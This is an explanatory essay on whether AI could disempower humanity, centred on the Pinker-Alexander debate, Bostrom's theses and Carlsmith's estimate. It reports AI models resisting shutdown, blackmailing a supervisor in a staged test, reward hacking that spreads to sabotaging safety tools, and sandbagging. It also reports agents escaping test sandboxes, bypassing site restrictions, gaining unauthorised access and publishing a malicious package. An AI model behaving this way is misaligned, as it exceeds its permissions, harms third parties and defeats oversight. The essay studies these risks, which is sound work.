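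Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained agents seriously, and he admitted in the letter that he had underestimated language models, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. He and Alexander disagree about whether greater intelligence would give a machine power over people in general.

### One quantity or many

Pinker's first argument, which Alexander quotes in his reply to the letter, is that pessimists treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to machines, and ends in omniscience. Pinker thinks intelligence is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others. He had explained why in a 2022 essay, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. The essay defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment.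 A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, so engineers would build better and better gadgets, each with its own dangers, but never an all-purpose superintelligence.

Pinker's definition doesn't support that conclusion, because it allows a single system to do well in a very large number of environments. One coach can learn both rule books, and one human brain can play basketball, practise law and mend a roof.

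Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that the argument for danger needs nothing more precise. He cites a 2017 joke paper which argues that no machine could be larger than a human, since every object is big in some ways and small in others. A snake, for example, may be many feet long but only a few inches tall. But a word that is vague in close cases can be clear in extreme ones, as when we say that a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

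That deals with the charge that "more intelligent than people" is meaningless, but it doesn't show that the more intelligent side wins. Blue whales are also bigger than people, and people hunted them almost to extinction. Alexander could reply that people won because they were cleverer, but that isn't enough to explain it, since people about as clever as we are had lived for some 300,000 years without endangering blue whales. The whalers of the twentieth century also had steamships, explosive harpoons and companies that paid for both.

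### The common factor in test scores

Alexander also has statistical evidence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind their scores *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats and primates. Alexander says the same is true of AI, with a single factor explaining about 80% of the variance in a model's scores "on any benchmark", from grammar to software engineering.

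The figure comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), and their finding is narrower. They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models on eight tests, which covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and the use of several languages. They then calculated the weighted average of the eight scores that best captures the differences between models. It accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the scores. Adding a second average, which emphasised mathematics and code, and a third, which mainly reflected programming, brought the total to about 97%. The 80% is for all eight tests together, so the share for any single test could be much lower, and the result doesn't cover other tests.

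Ruan and colleagues' findings are still good evidence against the idea that AI abilities are unrelated. Within each family of models, the main average of test scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in training. The researchers also used simple tests and the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

The factor can't show why the scores rise together. Suppose someone tests a hundred children aged five to fifteen on reading, arithmetic and the long jump. A single factor will explain most of the differences, because older children do better at all three, but practising the long jump wouldn't improve a child's reading. The models ranged from small to very large, and size may raise all their scores as age raises the children's. Pinker compares *g* to horsepower, which is useful for comparing cars but doesn't explain how they move. None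 of the eight tests measured running an experiment, keeping a secret or talking an official into something, so we can't infer from the 80% whether those abilities rise with the rest.

Alexander accepts that AI abilities are uneven, but argues that the weak ones will also pass the human level if progress continues, just later. Suppose a model is twice as good as people at hacking and an eighth as good at persuasion, on some sensible scale, and both abilities double every year. It will match people at persuasion in three years.

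The arithmetic works only if every ability keeps improving. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time on average, however clever they are. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, because much of the remaining error can't be removed. If so, a machine could become better than people at politics and gain very little from it.

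### Thinking faster than the world

Pinker's argument has another part, which is harder to answer. Knowledge about the world, he says, comes only from observation and experiment.

In their 2022 exchange, Aaronson had imagined an AI that says whatever Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. He argued that if similar versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and thousands of others worked together, people would have little left to do except understand and carry out the machines' ideas.

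Pinker answered that Einstein's brilliance did not extend to quantum physics or world politics, and that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each new element in a theory multiplies the number of candidates by ten, a thousandfold speed-up extends the search to theories with only three more elements. Aaronson correctly replied that he had assumed Einstein's talent for skipping hopeless candidates before adding the speed. But Pinker is also right that the particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials would still have to run, and that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold."

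The COVID-19 vaccines show how large this effect can be. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Manufacturing and testing took nearly all of the eleven months in between, so a machine that produced the same design instantly would have saved only a few days.

Any route to power that needs new physical technology, such as new weapons or factories run by robots, faces delays of this kind. A more intelligent designer may need fewer attempts, but it can't skip them all. The argument is much weaker against routes that need no new knowledge of the physical world. A computer responds to an attempted break-in within seconds, and a bank transfer needs no physical testing. Delays also only give people more time, which helps only if they have noticed the problem.

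### Hacking, persuasion and money

In 2026, capable AI models got past a badly built barrier while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off their safety controls for the test. About a thousand agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access, but they reached the internet in search of answers to the test, passed messages to one another and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

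Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford (not the Jared Kaplan of the scaling laws), told Mounk that nothing had "broken out". He thought the test environment failed because the people responsible were incompetent and negligent. He also objected to talk of a thousand conspirators, because the agents were one program running in parallel. He puts extinction by AI in the same class as an invasion by aliens, though he accepts that these products can do a lot of damage.

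Kaplan's account is a fair answer to anyone who sees the incident as a rebellion, but it does little to weaken step 5. Careless people will build barriers in the future too, and a stronger system would find more of the gaps. The fact that the thousand agents were one program isn't reassuring either, because copies of a program start with the same instructions and knowledge, while human conspirators have to recruit each other and worry about informers. But copies also share the same weaknesses, so a defence that stops one will often stop them all.

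Persuasion is another possible source of power, and the best evidence so far is about changing opinions. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo talk to about 2,000 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory. Belief in the theories fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. That is impressive for a short chat, but changing an opinion is much easier than getting someone to betray their employer. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

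A machine might not need to be much more persuasive than a person to recruit helpers. If it could talk to a million people and one in 10,000 agreed to help, it would have a hundred helpers. But some of the other 999,900 would tell the police, a journalist or the company running the model, so persuasion on this scale is hard to keep secret.

In Shapira's interview *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the former investment banker Prakash Narayanan argued that no single AI can take control of the future, because AI has many players and somebody has to pay for every data centre. He holds this view even though he expects AI to begin improving itself within a year.

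Money is a real obstacle for a rogue system now, but the obstacle is shrinking. Anthropic's agents cost $22 an hour in the experiment on weak and strong models. At that rate, running 10,000 agents around the clock would cost about $1.9 billion a year, which would be too much to hide. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed task falls fourfold a year. If so, the same work would cost about $120 million two years later. By comparison, the research firm Chainalysis estimates that criminals collected roughly $1.1 billion from ransomware in 2023.

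Competition between AI systems could also protect people if some of the strongest systems are on people's side. *Being Against Handoverism*, by Zvi, describes the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal to use well-behaved AI to monitor other AI and stay ahead of it. Barak thinks people would quickly lose control on the present path. The monitors may also fail in the same situations as the AI they monitor if they are copies of it or learned from the same data.

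### Handing over decisions

A machine that has to break in, bribe and persuade faces an obstacle at every stage, but people may remove the obstacles themselves. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical verdict on the exchange between Alexander and Pinker, contrasts their views on this point. Pinker sees AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard, while Alexander believes people will hand power over to AI.

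Some people building AI share this worry. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Critics now call the plan of letting AI systems take charge "handoverism". According to Zvi, leaders of other companies attribute something like it to Anthropic, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher there, rejects it. Zvi doesn't like the plan either, but he thinks every alternative he has heard, except not building superintelligence at all, is at least as bad or would soon collapse.

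The alternatives are unstable because careful supervision is expensive. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents that each make one important decision an hour, and a person needs ten minutes to check a decision. Checking every decision takes 167 people working constantly, or 1,667 if the agents become ten times faster. A competitor that checks one decision in twenty will have much lower costs, and its customers won't notice any difference unless something goes wrong.

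People can delegate decisions to AI systems without a lasting loss of control if they keep a realistic way of taking those decisions back. An airline passenger, similarly, gives up control of the plane only for a few hours. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) compares what AI systems can do with the combined ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, limit and interrupt them. If the systems improve faster, the gap between the two widens. The paper concedes that nobody has a common scale for measuring both, and that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety.

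### Slow institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-developed case that people will keep power. Their essay distinguishes inventing a method from building useful products, and both from reorganising work around them, which is much slower. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned the whole factory to suit the motors.

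AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed about two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Failures like this make institutions cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI.

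They also distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change the world. Ancient people had brains like ours but much less power, because they lacked our tools and institutions. On this view, AI makes the people who use it more powerful, provided they keep control with familiar methods such as audits, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly argues that people who predict doom rarely explain how catastrophe would happen and overlook how slowly technology spreads in practice. It adds that software can do terrible damage without acting on its own.

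Events since 2025 have supported parts of this picture. When Kapoor and his colleagues gave agents open research questions in July 2026, the agents' papers clearly failed. The case is weaker inside the AI companies, where adoption has been fast, as the growth in OpenAI's use of agents shows.

Slow adoption limits what hospitals and factories will let AI do, but a system that broke into a hospital's computers or misbehaved inside its developer's own network wouldn't have to wait for customers to adopt it. In these cases, protection has to come from the audits, permissions and cut-offs, and the Hugging Face incident shows that a leading company can get them wrong.

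### Disaster, loss of control and extinction

Even a successful attack would not amount to the end of humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki examine each link between an initial failure and a permanent outcome, and insist that evidence for one link doesn't establish the others. A dangerous process has to have effects in the real world, spread widely and outrun every attempt to stop it before it becomes a catastrophe for civilisation. Recovery then has to fail as well. The outcomes differ a great deal in what they require:

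| Outcome | What has to happen | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Serious harm spreads faster than people can contain it | Early detection, backups, medical defences |
| Permanent loss of control | People lose the important decisions and every realistic way of taking them back | Independent institutions, replaceable systems, people who can still do the work |
| Extinction | Every human being dies | Distance, shelter, adaptation, the machines' need for human workers |

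Of the three, a disaster requires the least, and some of its causes don't need superintelligence. Breakthrough Journal and Pinker both acknowledge this risk. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that an AI able to help someone design a virus could also help design vaccines against it, including one that works against many threats. That is a good reason not to ban the research, but a virus can spread before a vaccine is widely available. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took days to design but eleven months to reach the public, and the virus kept spreading during that time.

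Extinction is much harder to cause. If a catastrophe killed 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people, 820,000 would survive, many of them in remote places. In 2025 Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate. They couldn't describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival, but they didn't rule one out. They concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human help.

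The requirement of an aim can be disputed. People have unintentionally wiped out many species by clearing the forests where they lived, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophic risk doesn't require any intention to harm. But the two studies disagree less about extinction than they seem to. To destroy humanity as a side effect, a machine would have to transform the whole planet's environment over years, against everyone's resistance. That would take at least as much physical control as RAND's scenarios do.

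Pinker's point about chips and electricity is strong because an AI would need to run without human help. If it killed the people who repair power stations and make computer chips, it would soon stop working. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped to write, as an example of what he finds incredible. In that story, the superintelligence no longer needs human help. It cures most diseases, ends poverty and covers large areas with factories and solar panels before it kills anyone. So dependence on people protects them only until robots can run the whole chain of mines, factories and power stations, which happens by 2030 in *AI 2027*. Pinker also argues that the physical world is slow to change. This is a strong reason to doubt that date, but a much weaker reason to think that robots could never run the whole chain.

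Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could permanently lose power to AI in a process that need not start with an attack, and could remain alive and even prosperous throughout. A government might begin by asking AI for advice on its budget and later let it write the budget. After twenty years, few officials would remember how to do the work, and switching the system off would stop pensions and hospital payments. Each step might have looked sensible to ministers at the time.

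## Whether such a system would act against people

Step 6 is the claim that the system would have the wrong aims, so that if it could take power from people, it would try to. With the right aims, a system that wrote a government's budget might still serve it well, even if the government had forgotten how to write one itself. The argument requires only a system whose choices consistently push towards some outcome, even if, as Searle thought, machines have no real motives.

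### Any goal, but the same means

Two ideas support step 6. One is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A chess program is a small example. It scores the positions it could reach and picks the move that leads to the best score. If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the score, the program uses all its skill to lose. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips.

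The other idea is instrumental convergence. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable systems would tend to protect themselves and gather resources whatever their purpose, and Bostrom made this a general thesis. Stuart Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a system may also need to protect its goals. A machine whose goal is to make more paperclips has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, since the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

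The mild forms of both ideas are hard to deny, but they don't show that anyone is in danger. Orthogonality is only about what is possible. For example, a brilliant physicist could care only about stamps, though few do. Step 6 also needs the claim that the methods companies use will probably produce harmful goals, or at least that nobody can rely on them not to.

Convergence has the same problem. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together. Each has a counterpart in the way people treat money:

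| Claim about AI | The same claim about people |
|---|---|
| Power would help agents with many different goals | Money would help most people get what they want |
| Many intelligent agents will seek power | Most people seek money |
| Many will seek so much that success would permanently disempower humanity | Most people would take over the world for money |

Thorstad would find the contents of a bank useful, but he wouldn't rob one even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A machine with several goals might likewise recognize that power would be useful and still not seek it. The argument for catastrophe depends on the claim in the last row, but Bostrom's definition covers only the claim in the row above it.

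### Two senses of "intelligence"

In 2022 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. To get to superintelligence, its defenders need general intelligence of the human kind, which includes thinking about which goals are worth having, but to defend orthogonality they need the word to mean only skill at finding the means to a given goal. Müller and Cannon imagine a machine whose goal is to win at Go. It can work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They see no reason why a generally intelligent machine couldn't also work out that some things matter more than winning at Go.

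Häggström replied that it can. The machine may understand that people value their lives above a board game, just as a fraudster may understand what a victim cares about. It may even consider adopting people's view, but it will judge that change by its current goals, and caring less about Go would lead to fewer wins.

His reply fixes the logic of the argument, since knowing what people value is different from valuing it, but it doesn't show that a real machine would keep the same goal as it learned. People's goals change with experience, sometimes through reflection, and a trained network may have no goal as definite as the Go player's.

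### Counting possible goals

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most agents would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known attempt in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between a fixed number of states, each of which gives it some reward. In a simplified case, an agent can end up shut down or in one of three other states, and all four states have different rewards. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and only 6 of them give the highest one to being shut down. In the other 18, the agent does better by staying on.

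Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if one choice leads to a copy of everything another choice offers, and perhaps more, it is the better choice under at least as many ways of assigning rewards as the other is. They conjectured that agents that choose optimally would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

The first of Thorstad's three objections is that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown. A machine that wanted to disempower humanity would resist being switched off, but so might a machine that didn't want to disempower anyone. "Power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and a machine that wanted to save the whales would seek that too.

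Next, he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If we compare the number of states as before, most agents would now choose Dreamland. Defenders could answer that a sensible agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another. But then the number of states doesn't matter, and the argument that agents would avoid shutdown depended on that number.

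Thorstad's last objection is his most fundamental. He could help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In 18 of the 24 ways to assign those values to the four options, a crime gets the highest value. This doesn't mean he is lucky to be law-abiding, because his values weren't drawn at random.

Counting is therefore weak evidence about any agent whose training shaped its goals. But Thorstad's comparison assumes that training shapes an AI's values about as dependably as genes and upbringing shape those of a decent person, which is the point in dispute. His evidence for this assumption is thin. Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everybody tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would consider this. It refused and gave good moral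 reasons. The answer shows that the model has learned what people think of such plans, but an agent working on a task may not act on that knowledge.

### When power is worth the risk

Tarsney defends a qualified version of convergence. His agent faces a series of choices and chance events, and always takes the option with the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its goals are random, meaning any outcome is as likely as any other to be the one it likes best. Tarsney defines power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that the agent can bring about. He proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose an option that offers everything another does and more. If the extra power is useful for any goal, as money or energy might be, the agent is almost certain to choose that option.

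Real options are seldom so easy to compare, and Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives that outcome a 1 in 4 chance. Neither option is simply more powerful, because agents with different goals prefer different options. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers A, because B leaves a 1 in 12 chance of the disaster. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers B, because A gives it only a 1 in 9 chance of getting that outcome.

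Near-absolute power is different because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome would do well whatever its goals, so nearly every agent in Tarsney's model would be tempted by it. Whether an agent should try for it still depends on what it would give up. If complete success is worth 1 and failure 0, an agent whose prospects are worth 0.9 if it behaves should try only if its chance of success is above 90%, while an agent whose prospects are worth 0.2 should try if its chance is above 20%.

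Tarsney concludes that the thesis may be of little use for predicting how AI would behave in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power and trying for it is dangerous. It is much more informative about a system that could gain such power. Step 6 therefore depends partly on step 5, because the same machine might behave well while governments could stop it and badly once they couldn't.

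Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than one might expect. Tarsney says he hasn't shown that real AI systems will have random or nearly random goals. Their goals will depend on how companies make them, and companies now start by training them on text.

### Prediction without steering

Yudkowsky and Soares made the best-known case for step 6 in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, objects that this definition assumes the conclusion, because it implies that anything intelligent enough will shape the world. An economist can understand a market without running it, and Google Maps predicts a traffic jam without clearing it. On this view, language models also predict without steering.

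The complaint about the definition is fair. A pure text predictor has no evident goal of its own, but it can continue the words of someone who has one. Given the first half of a story about a swindler, it will write what the swindler does next. That is harmless on the page, but it could do harm if the model can send emails.

The review is wrong, though, to describe the parts of an agent that set goals and make plans as conventional software that people wrote and can read. In most of today's agents, the hand-written part is a fairly simple loop that passes the model's output to tools and returns the results. The model writes the plan and picks the next action, and developers train it to do this well. According to the review, steering takes feedback, memory, a means of acting and persistent goals. Agents already have the first three, at least in a basic form.

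It is harder to say whether these systems must also acquire persistent goals. According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Yudkowsky and Soares assume, with little argument, that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term aims. The reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with their book is about this assumption, because many people picture a much better ChatGPT rather than an independent agent. But companies also want AI employees that can work on their own, and a system that works on a project for a month needs something like a goal that lasts a month.

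### Values and vices from text

Training on text might also give a model good aims. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that neither of Bostrom's theses applies to language models. Living things want to survive and dominate because natural selection removed those that didn't. Language models have no such history, and companies keep the ones that users find helpful, so if anything they tend towards flattery. A model also learns its values from the same sentences as its facts. It is far more likely to complete "Killing innocent people is" with "wrong" than with "a sport". If asked to design a paperclip factory, it won't suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step.

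Heylighen allows one exception, that the model may have read the commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment. Something like this seems to have happened in a staged test in 2025, much like the one Hinton cited, in which Claude threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair to avoid being shut down. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. The company says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. If Anthropic is right about the cause, a model with no survival instinct learned to act as if it had one, partly from people's warnings about machines that do.

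Heylighen's second argument is that no agent could pursue "remove all obstacles" as a goal, because the list of possible obstacles never ends. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves a turn for 60 turns, has around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. But an agent can act without listing every obstacle, as a burglar does when breaking a window. An agent that can't foresee its problems has more reason to collect things that help with most problems, such as money and access. Heylighen's point about values is better, because it gives a reason to expect a model trained on human writing to start out with aims closer to human ones than randomly chosen aims would be.

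Later training may change how a model behaves. Heylighen discusses training on human approval, which favours pleasing people, but says little about the long training that leading models now get on tasks whose results can be checked.

### Goals that nobody chose

Reward training teaches a system to do whatever earns the reward, which may not be what the designer intended. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, a system lost points for every tomato plant it could see that needed water, so it put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing them. In another, a system learned to collect keys in a game full of them, and kept doing so when it should have been opening chests. Thorstad replies that these were simple systems, and that any modern language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake.

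A larger model that learns to cheat can still pick up other bad behaviour. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic study from November 2025 that used real programming exercises from Claude's training. The model found ways to score without solving the problems. It then began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. The model seems to have taken its rule-breaking as evidence of what sort of character it was.

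Yudkowsky and Soares draw a sweeping conclusion from this kind of result. They argue that nobody can choose precisely what these systems will want, because engineers grow them instead of building them. A superintelligence would almost surely want something whose pursuit killed everyone as a side effect, perhaps by using up the oxygen or giving off too much heat. The reviewer in The Argument partly agrees, since companies have failed to control how much their chatbots flatter users or how they respond to suicidal ones. But she notes that a model asked for 2 + 2 answers four every time, so training can make some behaviour completely reliable. After reading the book, she was still unsure whether anyone could make an AI want the right things.

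The step from "imprecise" to "fatal" is the weakest part of the book's case. Parents can't choose precisely what their children will want either, and most children don't become murderers. An imprecise goal is deadly only if the system has the power to achieve it and cares too little about people to hold back. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that small errors become large ones in a mind much more powerful than ours, which is plausible but hard to test on existing systems.

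Newport replies to Yudkowsky that today's systems are unpredictable but not uncontrollable. Nobody can say exactly what a model will write next, and some of its output will be strange or harmful, but that doesn't mean it is trying to escape control. The distinction is useful because a system pursuing a goal would try another method when the first was blocked, rather than just making occasional errors.

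### Tests with a shutdown

To test for that kind of persistence, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and answered further questions between 88% and 95% of the time. A plain instruction to accept shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else cut its rate to 2%.

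The models probably resisted shutdown because they put their instruction to finish the problems ahead of an unclear message about a script, rather than because they wanted to survive. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind's interpretability team told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team explained that the models would be wiped out and replaced by a better system, which should have made a model that cared about surviving resist harder.

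Thorstad adds that nobody in the study stood to be harmed, and that it was one study of one task. Clear instructions worked, so a developer can deal with this particular failure. That would be less reassuring if people had told a system to do something important and then needed to stop it quickly.

Other tests are harder to explain as confusion about instructions. Anthropic describes test cases in which a model went against the user's instructions to pursue a motive of its own, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. In some of these cases, models altered records or hid a change to code. Researchers designed the scenarios to bring out bad behaviour, so they show what models can do under pressure but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

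### Unintended actions in 2026

The incidents of 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in, involved real systems that belonged to other people. In another case, an unreleased OpenAI model was told to keep its test results private but got onto the internet and published them, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. In July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

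The UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar problem in August. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). SecurityWeek describes an incident in which the same model went to considerable lengths to publish a malicious software package, which 15 outside parties installed. Of four such cases, Anthropic remains most concerned about this one. It says the tendency to disregard possible harm to real systems has changed considerably in the models trained since.

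Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a live website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit on one of its own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

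Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. When Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Training by reward would explain this well. If an attempt that stops at an obstacle scores nothing and one that gets around it scores a point, training makes the model more likely to look for workarounds, unless the grader also checks how the model got the result.

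Some incidents don't fit this pattern. One model was told to stop before the last step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention forms, and Anthropic thinks it was filling in sample text, with no intention to deceive. Both incidents are examples of the unpredictability Newport describes. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*).

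The other cases don't fit Newport's description so well. A model that tries one route after another until it gets past a restriction has a goal in the sense that matters here, though only for as long as the task lasts. It also treats access as a means to an end, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. But none of the reports describes a model gathering power for use after its task was over, so they give no evidence for the claim in the last row of Thorstad's table.

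*Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (News, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. This number is less informative than it seems, because most of the incidents weren't known to have caused any harm, and some came from tests in which people were trying to make the models misbehave. We also can't calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks the models did in the same period.

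### Reading motives from behaviour

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged there to be a "very low, but not fully negligible" overall risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence for such a judgment if models know that they are being tested. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers think, and may deliberately do badly on some of them. The effect can also go the other way, as in a study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, where models that thought a lot about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

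A model's ability to recognize a test matters most if the model has the motive described in step 6, a lasting goal that people would oppose. Such a model has a reason to behave well until it has a good chance of success, as Tarsney's arithmetic implies, so it would pass the test. A model that cheats out of persistence will do so openly, and its developers can correct it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has such a goal, and that an honest model passes a safety test 97% of the time. If a model with a hidden goal can recognise the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers the 10% only to 9.8%. If it can't recognise the test and passes only 30% of the time, a pass lowers the figure to about 3%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a pass is weak evidence against a hidden goal when a model can tell it is being tested.

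## How the steps combine into a probability

Someone who has assigned a probability to each of the six steps can multiply them to get the probability that the whole argument holds, since it needs every step. This works only if each probability is conditional, meaning that it assumes the earlier steps have already come true. The probability for step 6, for instance, is the chance that an AI system would act against people if it were already far more capable than they are and could take power that they couldn't take back, not the chance that an ordinary system would do so.

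If each of the six steps has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 50% a step the total is under 2%, and at 90% it is 53%. So someone can consistently think every step probable and the conclusion improbable. If one person gives each step 80% and another gives each 90%, their totals differ by about a factor of two.

### Carlsmith's six premises

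In the best-known calculation of this kind, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI seeking power against its makers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered agents that outperform the best people at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and realistically understand how power would help those plans.

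| Premise | Chance, given the premises above it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such agents at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that wouldn't seek power are much harder to build than agents that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some agents in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
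| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith divides the argument differently from the six steps. His first premise covers roughly steps 1 to 3, and step 4 has no counterpart because he doesn't need AI to improve itself explosively. He also asks whether anyone would want to build agents, and gave that only 80% because collections of specialised programs might do most of the work.

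He thought it would be hard to build a system that never seeks power, but he expected ordinary tests to reveal many of the faulty ones before release and companies to fear lawsuits. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is still far from the end of human control.

In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. Raising the first row from 65% to 85% and the third from 40% to 60% would be enough to get there. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

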